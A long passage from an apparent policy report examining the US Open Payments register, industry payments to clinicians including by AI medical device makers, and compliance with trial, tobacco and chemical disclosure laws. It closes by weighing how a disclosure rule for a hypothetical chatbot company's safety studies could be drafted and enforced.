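Suppose a company sells an implanted heart monitor, and in January 2026 it pays a cardiologist $2,000 to speak at a dinner. CMS's *Reporting Entities* requires a company to report such payments if it operates in the United States and makes at least one product that Medicare, Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) pays for. A drug counts only if it needs a prescription, and a device counts only if it needs the FDA's approval or the company has to notify the FDA before selling it. The heart monitor meets these conditions.

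The cardiologist counts as a recipient because she is a physician and not one of the company's employees. The register also covers teaching hospitals and, since 2021, physician assistants, nurse practitioners and some other specialised nurses. It does not cover psychologists, or scientists without a clinical licence.

In 2026 a company can leave out a payment of less than $13.82, unless its payments to the recipient total more than $138.13 for the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. The speaking fee is far above that, so the company must report the cardiologist's name, the amount, the date, any product involved and the nature of the payment, such as consulting, travel or food. Payments in kind count too. Companies must also report doctors' ownership stakes in them, but not shares that trade on a stock exchange.

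The company sends its records for 2026 to CMS early in 2027, and the cardiologist then has 45 days, from 1 April to 15 May, to check the company's report about her. CMS's *What is the Open Payments Program?* explains that the agency does not mediate disputes, so if she thinks the fee was really $200, she has to settle the matter with the company. The company then has another 15 days to make corrections. If the two still disagree, CMS publishes the company's figure and marks it as disputed. CMS publishes the data by 30 June, almost 18 months after the dinner.

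Payments for research on new products can take much longer to appear. The act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests*, allows them to stay confidential until the FDA approves the product or four years have passed, whichever comes first.

The act set fines of $1,000 to $10,000 for each payment a company fails to report, up to $150,000 a year. If the company knowingly fails to report, the fines rise to between $10,000 and $100,000 per payment, up to $1 million a year. CMS rarely imposes these fines. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) records no fines that year, nine warning letters and four completed audits. CMS also contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, which led to corrections or updates to 2,170 records. Even the largest fines would be small for a company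 such as AbbVie, which reported about $585 million in payments for 2024.

Companies reported $14.67 billion in payments and ownership interests for 2025. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) breaks this down into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership interests and $3.92 billion in general payments, which are those made outside a research agreement. The reports covered 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other clinicians and 1,327 teaching hospitals.

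Most doctors who appear in the register have received little. *Ask a Doctor a Question* summarises a study of general payments between 2013 and 2022, when companies paid about $12 billion to more than 800,000 physicians, or 57% of the profession. The median was $48. The top 0.1% of orthopaedic surgeons received more than $4.8 million on average.

### Did publication change what companies paid?

In laboratory experiments, advisers were more likely to turn down a conflict of interest if they would have to disclose it. Doctors seem to have reacted much less. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda (2021) tracked payments from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs to about 50,000 physicians before and after the register opened. They estimated that disclosure reduced monthly payments by 2% on average. The reduction was smaller for doctors who had been receiving the most money, and payments rose for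 about one in seven drug-doctor pairs.

Companies don't appear to have cut back nationally either. General payments grew 26%, from $3.12 billion in 2018 to $3.92 billion in 2025. The reporting threshold, which CMS adjusts for consumer prices, rose 28% over the same years. So companies spent about as much in real terms, although the 2025 figure also includes payments to nurses and physician assistants. These totals cannot show what companies would have paid without the law, and no national register existed before 2013 to provide a baseline.

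### Prescribing

Open Payments has made it much easier to study whether payments to doctors are associated with what they prescribe. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies of drug company payments. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the company's drugs or to more expensive prescribing. The other six found a link in some of their analyses. Amarnath Annapureddy and colleagues (2020) studied 145,900 patients with implanted defibrillators and found that they were much more likely to have a device from the company that had paid their doctor the most.

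A company may simply pay doctors who already like its products, so Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller (2021) compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment. Prescribing rose in the months just after the payment, and had not been rising faster than other doctors' beforehand. However, the drugs these doctors chose were only slightly less effective, and when a drug lost its patent, the doctors its maker had paid moved their patients to cheap generic versions as quickly as other doctors did.

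It is less clear whether publishing payments changes prescribing. Maine and West Virginia had disclosure laws before the national law, and Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2012) found that the state laws had little or no effect on doctors' use of generic drugs and did not reduce spending. Massachusetts began requiring disclosure in 2009. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) compared doctors near its border with doctors in neighbouring states, and found that prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug they examined. But the Massachusetts law also banned some gifts, so disclosure may not be the only cause of the fall.

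The national evidence is patchy too. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* notes that earlier research associated the 2013 law with fewer brand-name prescriptions, but only for certain drugs and in certain areas. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* describes the findings on state laws as "diverse".

### Patients hardly use it

One aim of the register was to let patients judge their own doctors. Kanter and colleagues ran a national survey in 2014, around the time the register opened. Among respondents whose doctor the researchers could identify, about 65% had recently seen a doctor who took industry payments. Only 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken any.

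Kanter, Daniel Carpenter, Lisa Lehmann and Michelle Mello surveyed the public again in 2016. Disclosure had raised the share of people who knew the information was public by about ten percentage points, but had not detectably raised the share who knew whether their own doctor had taken payments, so very few patients can have looked theirs up. The same team found that trust in doctors fell after the register opened, even among patients whose own doctor had taken no payments. These patients apparently heard that doctors take money from companies but did not check whether theirs did.

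Parents might use a register of AI companies' payments differently from how patients use registers of payments to doctors. A patient needs a doctor and may find it awkward to change to another, while a parent who hears a psychiatrist on television can easily ignore her. But the parent would still have to think of looking her up in the register.

Other people do use Open Payments. In 2018 reporters at The New York Times and ProPublica used it, among other sources, to find that José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in company payments in dozens of research articles. He resigned within days. Without the register, the reporters would have had to rely on much more scattered records.

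Researchers can also use the register to check many declarations at once. In *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025) looked up 296 American physicians who were authors of talks at a 2023 surgical conference. Seventy-three had received more than $10,000 from industry in the previous two years, and 37 of them disclosed no conflict in the presentation. Some of the 37 may have had a reasonable excuse, because the researchers counted "no relevant conflicts" as a failure to disclose and did not check whether the payments concerned the subject of the talk. The check was rough, but nobody could do even that for Fernhill's psychiatrists.

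### Research money is hard to read

A register's entry for a research payment can make it seem that a doctor received much more money than she did. In *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*, Su, Hammadeh and colleagues (2026) added up $33.9 billion in payments for research led by physicians between 2016 and 2022. Companies paid only 1.7% of this money directly to the physicians. About a fifth went to teaching hospitals and almost all the rest to other organisations.

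The company reports the total and the names of the lead researchers, but does not have to separate their pay from the cost of the study. If a psychiatrist ran a $3 million drug trial, her entry could show $3 million even if nearly all of it paid for nurses, scans and laboratory tests. Su and colleagues worry that such figures could discourage doctors from doing research. A reader who knows that most research money pays for expenses may make the opposite error and overlook a large personal fee.

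### What makers of AI medical devices report

In 2024 an AI tool that predicts how prostate cancer will develop entered a widely used set of treatment guidelines. David-Dan Nguyen, a trainee urologist at the University of Toronto, checked Open Payments to see whether its maker had paid any of the doctors involved, and found nothing. The FDA had not authorised the tool at that point, according to *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque* (Palmer, 2025). Nguyen, Kanter and their co-authors then searched the register for every device on the FDA's list of authorised AI products, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2025.

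Payments were linked to only 79 of 846 AI-powered medical devices. Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing* puts the total at $120.2 million between 2017 and 2023. Cardiologists received $46.6 million and radiologists $20.4 million. Psychiatrists and neurologists together received $7.9 million, about 80% of it for research.

Two months later, *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) reported a total half as large for the same years.

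| | Nguyen, Kanter and co-authors | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payments counted | General and research | General only |
| Total, 2017–2023 | $120.2 million | $59.3 million |
| Recipients | 53,137 health professionals, plus teaching hospitals | 46,315 clinicians |
| General payments in 2017 | $6.6 million | $5.3 million |
| General payments in 2023 | $13.3 million | $14.5 million |
| Matches with the FDA's list | 79 of 846 devices | 95 of 390 companies |

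Research payments account for nearly all of the difference. Bergman and colleagues put them at about $60 million, which would bring their total to $119 million. Nguyen's team counted $59.1 million for research and $61.1 million in general payments. (AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023* gives a total of $179 million, but only because it counts the research money twice.)

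The smaller differences probably come from how each team matched products to payments. Bergman and his co-authors included all payments from companies that sold only AI devices, but for companies that also sold other devices, they included only the payments tied to an AI product. This may be why they found more companies than Nguyen's team found devices. They checked a sample of their matches and found they had captured 89% of the value of the payments.

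On either count, general payments at least doubled in six years. Some of that growth may reflect the wider reporting rule, since the register covered nurses and physician assistants in 2023 but not in 2017. AI devices still accounted for only about 1% of device companies' general payments in 2023. Nearly all the clinicians had received food or drink, and payments averaged about $1,280 per clinician over seven years.

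The money was concentrated in a few specialties. Three quarters of heart-rhythm specialists received payments, and Biosense Webster alone provided 82.5% of the money they received. Several of the biggest payers, including Medtronic and Siemens, are long-established device makers that have added AI to some of their products. None of the devices the FDA had authorised by mid-2025 used a large language model, so these payments don't show who is paid to advise on chatbots.

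### What a missing entry means

Nguyen's team and Bergman's disagree about the companies that do not appear. Bergman and his co-authors think most of them paid no clinicians, because a company that needs FDA authorisation for its device has to comply with the act. Nguyen told Palmer that some had probably made no payments, but that a large majority probably had relationships with clinicians that they did not have to report.

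The regulation only partly supports either view. eCFR's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests*, an online version of the rules that the government keeps up to date, covers a device only if it requires FDA approval or notification and public insurance can pay for it. Bergman's argument addresses only the FDA requirement. A company could have no duty to report if Medicare does not pay for its authorised device.

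The regulation covers products even when public insurance pays for them as part of a larger sum, such as a single fee for a hospital stay. Kanter suggested to Palmer that makers of radiology software might be exempt because hospitals buy it themselves and insurers don't pay for it separately, but a bundled payment does not in itself exempt them. A small company could easily misread the rule, though.

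A company's absence from the register does not show whether it paid doctors, because a company with nothing to report does not have to file. A company could be missing because it paid nobody, had no duty to report, or broke the law by not reporting.

### Why chatbots fall outside the law

The same definition excludes much of the AI that doctors and patients now use.

| | Implanted heart monitor that uses AI | AI that writes up doctors' notes | Fernhill's chatbot |
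|---|---|---|---|
| Can Medicare, Medicaid or CHIP pay for it? | Yes | Perhaps, as part of a larger payment | No |
| Does it need FDA approval or notification? | Yes | Generally not | Not if Fernhill makes no medical claims |
| Must the maker report payments because of it? | Yes | No | No |

The FDA test depends largely on what a company says its product is for, so Fernhill's chatbot could become a medical device if the company sold it as a treatment for depression. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the definition of a device, including certain programs for administration and general wellness.

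A company that makes one covered product may also have to report payments unrelated to it, depending on the product's share of revenue and how the company is organised. Suppose Fernhill has yearly revenue of $1 billion and starts selling a sleep monitor that Medicare pays for. If the monitor brings in $50 million, or 5% of revenue, Fernhill has to report only payments related to the monitor. If it brings in $150 million, or 15%, Fernhill has to report all its payments to doctors, including the psychiatrists' fees for advice about the chatbot. It could still avoid reporting those fees by running the chatbot as a separate division.

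AI companies with covered devices already report to the register. Aidoc, whose software helps radiologists, reported $83,517.50 in general payments for 2024. Anthropic is not on CMS's list of companies for that year, but this doesn't show whether it paid any doctors.

### The clinicians who advise OpenAI

OpenAI gets advice on health from several groups of experts. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced six people who would advise the company on how its products should treat users, including what ChatGPT should do in sensitive situations. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example about parental controls. Some of the mental health clinicians and researchers in OpenAI's Global Physician Network also help to shape and test ChatGPT's responses.

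A larger group of physicians, 260 from around the world, helped to develop ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions, according to the Becker's article *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. Many of them had also contributed to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well its models handle health care tasks. Becker's names 13 HealthBench contributors who work for American health systems, including Stanford, Mount Sinai and Mass General Brigham.

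OpenAI did not mention pay when it announced the council, and Becker's does not report whether the physicians received any. Some may have been paid, and others may have given their time because the work interested them or they wanted chatbots to be safer. Without a record of payment, there is no basis for assuming either that OpenAI paid these people or that they volunteered.

Even if the Sunshine Act applied to OpenAI, it would not cover payments to most of the council. Five of the six members have PhDs and no listed medical degree. They study subjects such as young people's use of media and digital treatment for depression, so a journalist might well call them about teenagers and chatbots. The sixth, Robert Ross, began his career as a paediatrician, and OpenAI would have to report any payment to him if he still had a licence to practise. It would also have to report payments to the 13 American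 physicians, except any still training as residents. It would not have to report payments to doctors who practise only abroad.

Fernhill's psychiatrist would appear in the register under the same rule. Her fee would count, and the free computing probably would too, as in-kind support for research she leads. If Fernhill replaced her with a psychologist who gave the same advice and interviews, the payments would no longer be listed.

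### Proposals to widen the register

Kanter suggests extending the reporting rules to products that do not need FDA authorisation. That would probably cover the makers of some software that hospitals use. It would not cover Fernhill, because Medicare would still not pay for the chatbot. To cover Fernhill, Congress would also have to drop or replace the insurance test, and then decide which of the many companies that sell software should report.

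She also wants lawmakers to consider payments to people who are not clinicians. Hospitals often choose AI products through committees, and a company can now pay an administrator on one without reporting it. A longer list of recipients is workable in principle, since France's 2011 disclosure law requires health product companies to report benefits they give to medical students, patient groups and media companies as well as to doctors. Adding psychologists and university researchers would matter most for advice on chatbots and mood.

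States such as California or New York could act without waiting for Congress and require AI companies to disclose what they pay doctors. The Sunshine Act stops states from requiring the same information from companies that already report to CMS, but they can still require reports from companies the Act does not cover. States could probably require them to disclose payments to psychologists too, since the federal register does not collect that information.

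Other proposals would make the entries more useful. Su and his co-authors want companies to report a doctor's personal pay separately from research costs, which would show how much of Fernhill's support went to the psychiatrist herself and how much to her laboratory. Chhabra and his co-authors want speakers to state how much they received, because a declaration of "consulting fees" could mean $500 or $500,000.

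None of these changes would explain why the AI devices are missing. To find out, CMS would need the maker of every authorised device to submit a short yearly statement, either confirming that it had made no payments or explaining why it did not have to report them. CMS could identify the makers from the list of devices that the FDA already publishes.

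## Have earlier laws on disclosing studies been obeyed?

American and European laws have required drug, tobacco and chemical companies to disclose research into the harm their products may do. Regulators enforced most of these laws weakly, and many companies and universities broke them. But some rules worked much better than others, and a few worked without any fines.

### How a trial registry works

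A trial registry is a public database in which researchers enter a clinical trial before it starts and post its results afterwards. Suppose Fernhill had to enter each of its five mood studies in a registry before recruiting any teenagers. Each entry would give the planned number of participants, the main outcome and the expected finishing date. If Fernhill then published only two of the studies, anyone could see that three were missing and check whether either paper had replaced its planned main outcome with a more flattering one.

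The registry works only if Fernhill registers its studies before they begin. At that point it doesn't know which will turn out badly, so it cannot leave those out. If it could wait for the results, it might register only the two reassuring studies, and its record would look complete.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers were registering such trials in advance, only two did. Registration may not fully explain the drop, because routine care for heart disease had also improved, leaving new treatments less room to help.

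### The journals' ultimatum

A 1997 US law required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but compliance was incomplete (Sim and Detmer, *Beyond Trial Registration*, 2005). In September 2004, after the paroxetine scandal, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its eleven member journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would refuse to consider unregistered trials. Trials that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient joined, and older trials had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

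According to the ICMJE, the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and more than 40,000 by April 2007. The editors had no legal powers. A company with an embarrassing result might not care whether *The Lancet* would publish it, but the company had to decide whether to register the trial while it still hoped for a good result.

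The policy required researchers to register their trials but not to post the results, and some registered late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their main endpoint between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results in a registry for 46%, although 81% had results available somewhere within five years. The threat also works only on people who need the journals, and Fernhill could publish its reassuring studies on its own website.

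### The American law of 2007

In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required results as well as registration. Whoever is responsible for a covered trial must post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The act generally excludes phase 1 trials, the earliest in people. For ten years, lawyers and researchers disagreed about which other trials it covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of these disagreements, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

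DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Of the 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time, 964 had reported late, and 1,523 had not reported. The share reporting on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

After adjusting for the type of trial and the sponsor's experience, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its trials on time. A university has little reason to hide a failed trial of someone else's drug, so much of the non-compliance was probably neglect. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had run them. That would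 be expected if companies were withholding bad results, though the researchers didn't look at what the results showed.

The law allows fines of up to $12,103 a day for each trial, after adjusting for inflation, according to DeVito and colleagues. They estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine.

According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement, the agency first sends a "pre-notice" asking the responsible company or researcher to correct the problem. It then reviews the case and may send a formal notice of noncompliance. Only those who fail to act within 30 days of the formal notice risk the daily fine. The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed, so nobody risked a fine before then.

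Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send more notices, impose fines and publish its pre-notices. The FDA (2024) granted part of the petition. It agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). It had still not fined anyone by November, when the campaign group TranspariMED last updated its account.

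The FDA's main failing was that it wrote to so few people. The letters it did send, called pre-notices, seem to have worked. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross reported in 2021 that most recipients then posted their results, usually within weeks.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results posted. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that "far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The estimate doesn't show this, because it includes publicly funded trials and the missing results are unknown.

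TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker that put the share of missing results lower, at 21.5%. The estimates differ because it isn't always clear which trials the law covers, and officials may have to search a trial's files to find out. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the government had itself misread the law's scope and wrongly excused many trials completed between 2007 and 2017.

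TranspariMED, which had proposed the mass email, expects it to bring in hundreds of results. Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the email might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought the FDA should simply start fining people.

### The European Union

The EU also gives researchers a year to post results. Its older rule covered drug trials conducted since 2004, and about half of those due had not complied by 2018, according to *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018). A new regulation took effect in 2022, with a new registry called CTIS. Researchers must now post a scientific summary and a version for lay readers, as the regulators explain in EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). (The EMA is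 the European Medicines Agency.)

*Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study, led by Bruckner, of the first 234 trials whose results were due under the new regulation. Researchers had posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, but had posted nothing of substance for the other 98. Bruckner's team also found 47 documents, posted as results, that left out a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases the team couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited anyone. Regulators had not been checking what the files contained.

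The EMA responded quickly. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency now publishes the share of due results that are missing, which it put at under 10% in September. The agency may be counting empty documents that Bruckner's team rejected as results, and it knows which researchers have permission to report late. Some researchers may also have posted results since his study. The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that more than 90% of trials have usable results.

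| Trials counted | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|
| US, September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 41% | 64% |
| US, 2026 (FDA) | Not given | 70% |
| US, 2026 (tracker cited by TranspariMED) | Not given | 79% |
| EU, older registry, 2018 (Goldacre and colleagues) | Not given | 50% |
| EU, new registry, 2026 (Bruckner) | 50% | 58%, excluding documents without real results |
| EU, new registry, September 2026 (EMA, as reported by Bruckner) | Not given | More than 90%, contents unchecked |

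Each EU country is responsible for enforcement. Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022) found that regulators in seven large EU countries could impose fines of up to €250,000, but only for trials launched after January 2022. According to Bruckner, none had been imposed by May 2026. Reminders have been more effective so far. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* describes how six national regulators pursued missing results, an effort TranspariMED called "remarkably successful".

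### Tobacco: old documents and new research

The tobacco companies opened their files under settlements with Minnesota in May 1998 and 46 other states that November. Judge Kessler later extended the companies' duty to release documents until 2021. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps more than 14 million of the documents in an online library that anyone can search.

The tobacco settlements made past company documents public, but they did not create a general duty to publish new research. A study that Philip Morris ran in 2005, for example, would reach the archive only if somebody obtained it in a lawsuit.

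Section 904 of the Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires tobacco companies to give the FDA all documents developed after the act passed that relate to the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their products. If the FDA asks, they must also hand over the underlying data from any research they conducted, supported or possess. A similar law for chatbots would require Fernhill to give a regulator all five of its mood studies, whatever the results.

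The FDA has used only part of this power. Its guidance said it generally did not intend to act against companies that submitted only the documents they had developed in the second half of 2009, provided they did so on time. The public sees even less than the FDA, because section 904 does not require the agency to publish the health documents, and companies can claim protection for trade secrets, which courts may treat as property. Congress required the FDA to publish the quantities of harmful substances in each brand within three years, but the FDA had not done so ten years after the act. Outsiders therefore can't measure compliance with section 904 as DeVito measured it for drug trials.

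The public learns much more when a company needs the FDA's permission. Under another part of the act, a company must get permission to advertise a tobacco product as less harmful, and the FDA must publish the application, apart from trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. Philip Morris International applied in 2016 for IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. Stanton Glantz (2018), a critic of the industry, reviewed the company's studies and found that Americans who switched to IQOS did not differ detectably from those who kept smoking on 23 of 24 measures of potential harm. The trial was short and fairly small, so it could easily have missed real benefits. In 2020 the FDA let the company say that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces the risk of disease.

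### Chemicals and DuPont

For chemicals, the duty to disclose depends on what the company finds. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the EPA of information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. The EPA generally allows 30 days. The duty covers accidental discoveries as well as planned studies, but the company first judges whether a risk is substantial. It need not report reassuring results, so the notices alone would make chemicals seem more dangerous than they are.

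The act also generally bars a company from keeping a health and safety study of a chemical confidential once the chemical is on the market, although the EPA can withhold details that would reveal how the company makes it or the proportions in a mixture. This gives the public a stronger right to the research itself than section 904 does. But companies often claimed that the chemical's name was secret, so a reader might learn that a chemical had caused tumours in rats but not which chemical. In 2010 the EPA said it would generally reject such claims. Publication also depends on the EPA posting the reports it receives. The Intercept reported in 2021 that the agency had received at least 1,240 risk reports since January 2019 and had put only one in its public database. The agency resumed posting them the following year.

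Companies had widely ignored the duty to report. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million each, for companies that searched their files and handed over what they should have reported. They submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some may have included studies they weren't sure they had to report, just to be safe, but the number suggests that the law had brought in only part of what companies knew.

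A serious finding at DuPont stayed hidden from the EPA for about 20 years. The company used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed from at least one woman to her baby. It later found the chemical in local drinking water. The EPA learned of the blood test in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying.

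The EPA accused DuPont of failing to report what it knew, and in December 2005 the company settled without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this its largest administrative penalty under any environmental law. DuPont's sales that year were about $27 billion, so the $16.5 million total equaled less than six hours of sales.

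The act allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day. For the blood test alone, the maximum for nearly twenty years of not reporting would have been about $180 million, although a time limit on bringing cases might have reduced that. DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, later paid $671 million, about forty times the actual penalty, to settle about 3,550 claims from people who blamed PFOA for their illnesses.

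### What went with compliance

No government has tested these rules against each other, so any ranking of their features is partly guesswork. The clearest difference is whether outsiders knew what had to be disclosed. Drug researchers register their trials before they have results, so DeVito could list which results were missing, whereas nobody could have compiled a list of the reports DuPont had not sent. Registration before the results are known is probably the most important feature, because without it nobody can tell who is breaking the rule.

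The journals' ultimatum suggests that disclosure rules also work better when an organization can withhold something researchers value. Research funders can do this too. US agencies can withhold grants from those who break the 2007 law, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, and a French ministry has cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report trials, according to TranspariMED.

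A gatekeeper usually has less power once the product is on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many studies the FDA had allowed companies to finish after approval were behind schedule or overdue. But RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that companies had completed the promised or required studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined, and had published most of the results. Both findings could be true if companies finish late. In Europe, researchers who checked registered studies of medicines already on sale concluded that companies and other sponsors needed to get better at posting protocols and results, according to BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026). Fernhill's mood studies would also be studies of a product already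 in use, since teenagers are already using the chatbot.

Publicly listing sponsors that fail to report can get more results disclosed, even without fines. The Oxford team behind the 2020 study lists each overdue American trial and its sponsor on the Bennett Institute's site *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, and runs a similar site for Europe. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wrote to universities in 2019 about their missing results and warned that it might call them to explain. By May 2021 the leading British universities and hospitals had reported results for 94% of their due trials on the older European registry, compared with 55% for similar institutions across Europe. Universities may be easier to shame than companies, though, because they usually have less to lose from a bad result.

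There is less evidence on fines. Drug regulators have rarely imposed them, so the poor record on trials shows only what happens when fines are threatened but seldom enforced. The 10,000 chemical reports suggest that companies respond when penalties seem likely and a deadline is near.

A fine also has to be large compared with what the company gains from silence. Suppose again that a bad result would cost Fernhill $50 million once it became public, and that there is a one in five chance of anyone finding out if the company stays quiet. If discovery brought the same $50 million loss plus a $10 million fine, the expected cost of silence would be

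0.20 × ($50 million + $10 million) = $12 million.

Fernhill would save $38 million on average by breaking the law. The fine would have to reach $200 million to eliminate that saving. If a public registry raised the chance of discovery to 90%, a fine of about $6 million would be enough.

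## Can a disclosure rule for AI companies be drafted and enforced?

A public registry would make it easier to catch a company that hid a bad result, but only if lawmakers could clearly define what belongs in it, which is harder for AI than for drugs. A drug trial has a starting date, a list of patients and, usually, a regulator waiting for the outcome. Fernhill, by contrast, tests its chatbot all day, and most of the tests involve no people.

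Suppose a legislature's first draft required a company to register every safety study of a product before the study starts, and to post the methods, results and anonymised data within a year of finishing it. The company would also have to report each year everything of value it gave to researchers, clinicians and evaluators. The draft would plainly cover Fernhill's five mood studies and its two psychiatrists, but it would be harder to apply to everything else the company does.

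### What counts as a study

Whenever Fernhill's engineers change the chatbot, software sends it 2,000 invented messages, some from imaginary teenagers in distress, and scores the replies. At ten changes a week, that is more than a million scored replies a year. Fernhill also tests new designs on some users, mostly to see which version people use longer, and its analysts search old chats whenever somebody has a question.

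If each automated test counted as a study, Fernhill alone would fill the registry with a million entries a year, and few readers would find the five that mattered. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay on whether popular proposals for AI law could work, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues list volume and evasion among the main difficulties with registration. A company could evade the rule by hiding an awkward study among thousands of trivial ones.

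The law must therefore define when ordinary testing becomes a study that the company has to register. Possible criteria are a written plan, a minimum number of users, and a finding of serious harm.

| Fernhill's work | Written plan | At least 1,000 users | Finding of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mood studies with 100 teenagers each | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the result is bad and Fernhill calls it serious |
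| Automated tests of each new version | One plan covers them all | Missed, because no users take part | Caught only after a bad failure |
| Trial of two button colours on 400,000 users | Missed, because the plan does not concern harm | Caught | Missed |
| Analyst's chance discovery that late-night users mention self-harm more often | Missed | Caught if the chats came from enough users | Caught |

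A written plan best fits the idea of a safety study, and it exists before anyone knows the result. But a disclosure rule based on written plans rewards companies for not writing things down.

A minimum sample size is easier to check, but it would cover the wrong studies. A study that compares 50 heavy users with 50 light ones has a standard error of about 0.20 standard deviations, the figure in the earlier example of selective reporting. Chance affects studies of this size most, so a company gains most by choosing which ones to report. A threshold of 1,000 users would exempt them all, while still covering tests of button colours. Lawmakers could lower the threshold and count only studies that measure health, mood or safety, but then Fernhill might split one study of 300 teenagers into several small ones. To prevent this, the rule would have to add together the samples of studies done on the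 same question within a year.

A rule that requires disclosure only when a company finds serious harm produces few disclosures and covers harms found by accident. American chemical law works this way, and DuPont's long silence about PFOA shows the risk of letting the company decide what is serious. Fernhill's managers could argue for months about whether a fall in mood of 0.20 standard deviations counts as serious harm.

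A combination would probably work better than any one of these. Fernhill would register any planned investigation of harm to people, whatever its size, before collecting or analysing the data. It would separately report serious harm that it found by accident. For its automated tests, it would keep one standing entry that listed the tests and the pass mark, and add results every three months for each version it had released. If Fernhill dropped a test that the chatbot kept failing, readers would see the change.

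### Ways round the rule

The simplest way to avoid registering a study is to leave the plan unwritten, with a manager describing it aloud to the analyst who carries it out. This would work for a quick search of old chats, but would hardly work for a year-long study of teenagers, which needs consent forms, payments to participants and often a contractor. The rule could treat spending on recruiting participants, or a logged search of users' chats for signs of illness, as evidence that a study had begun. It could also require a senior executive to certify every year that the company's list of studies was complete. The heads of publicly traded American companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

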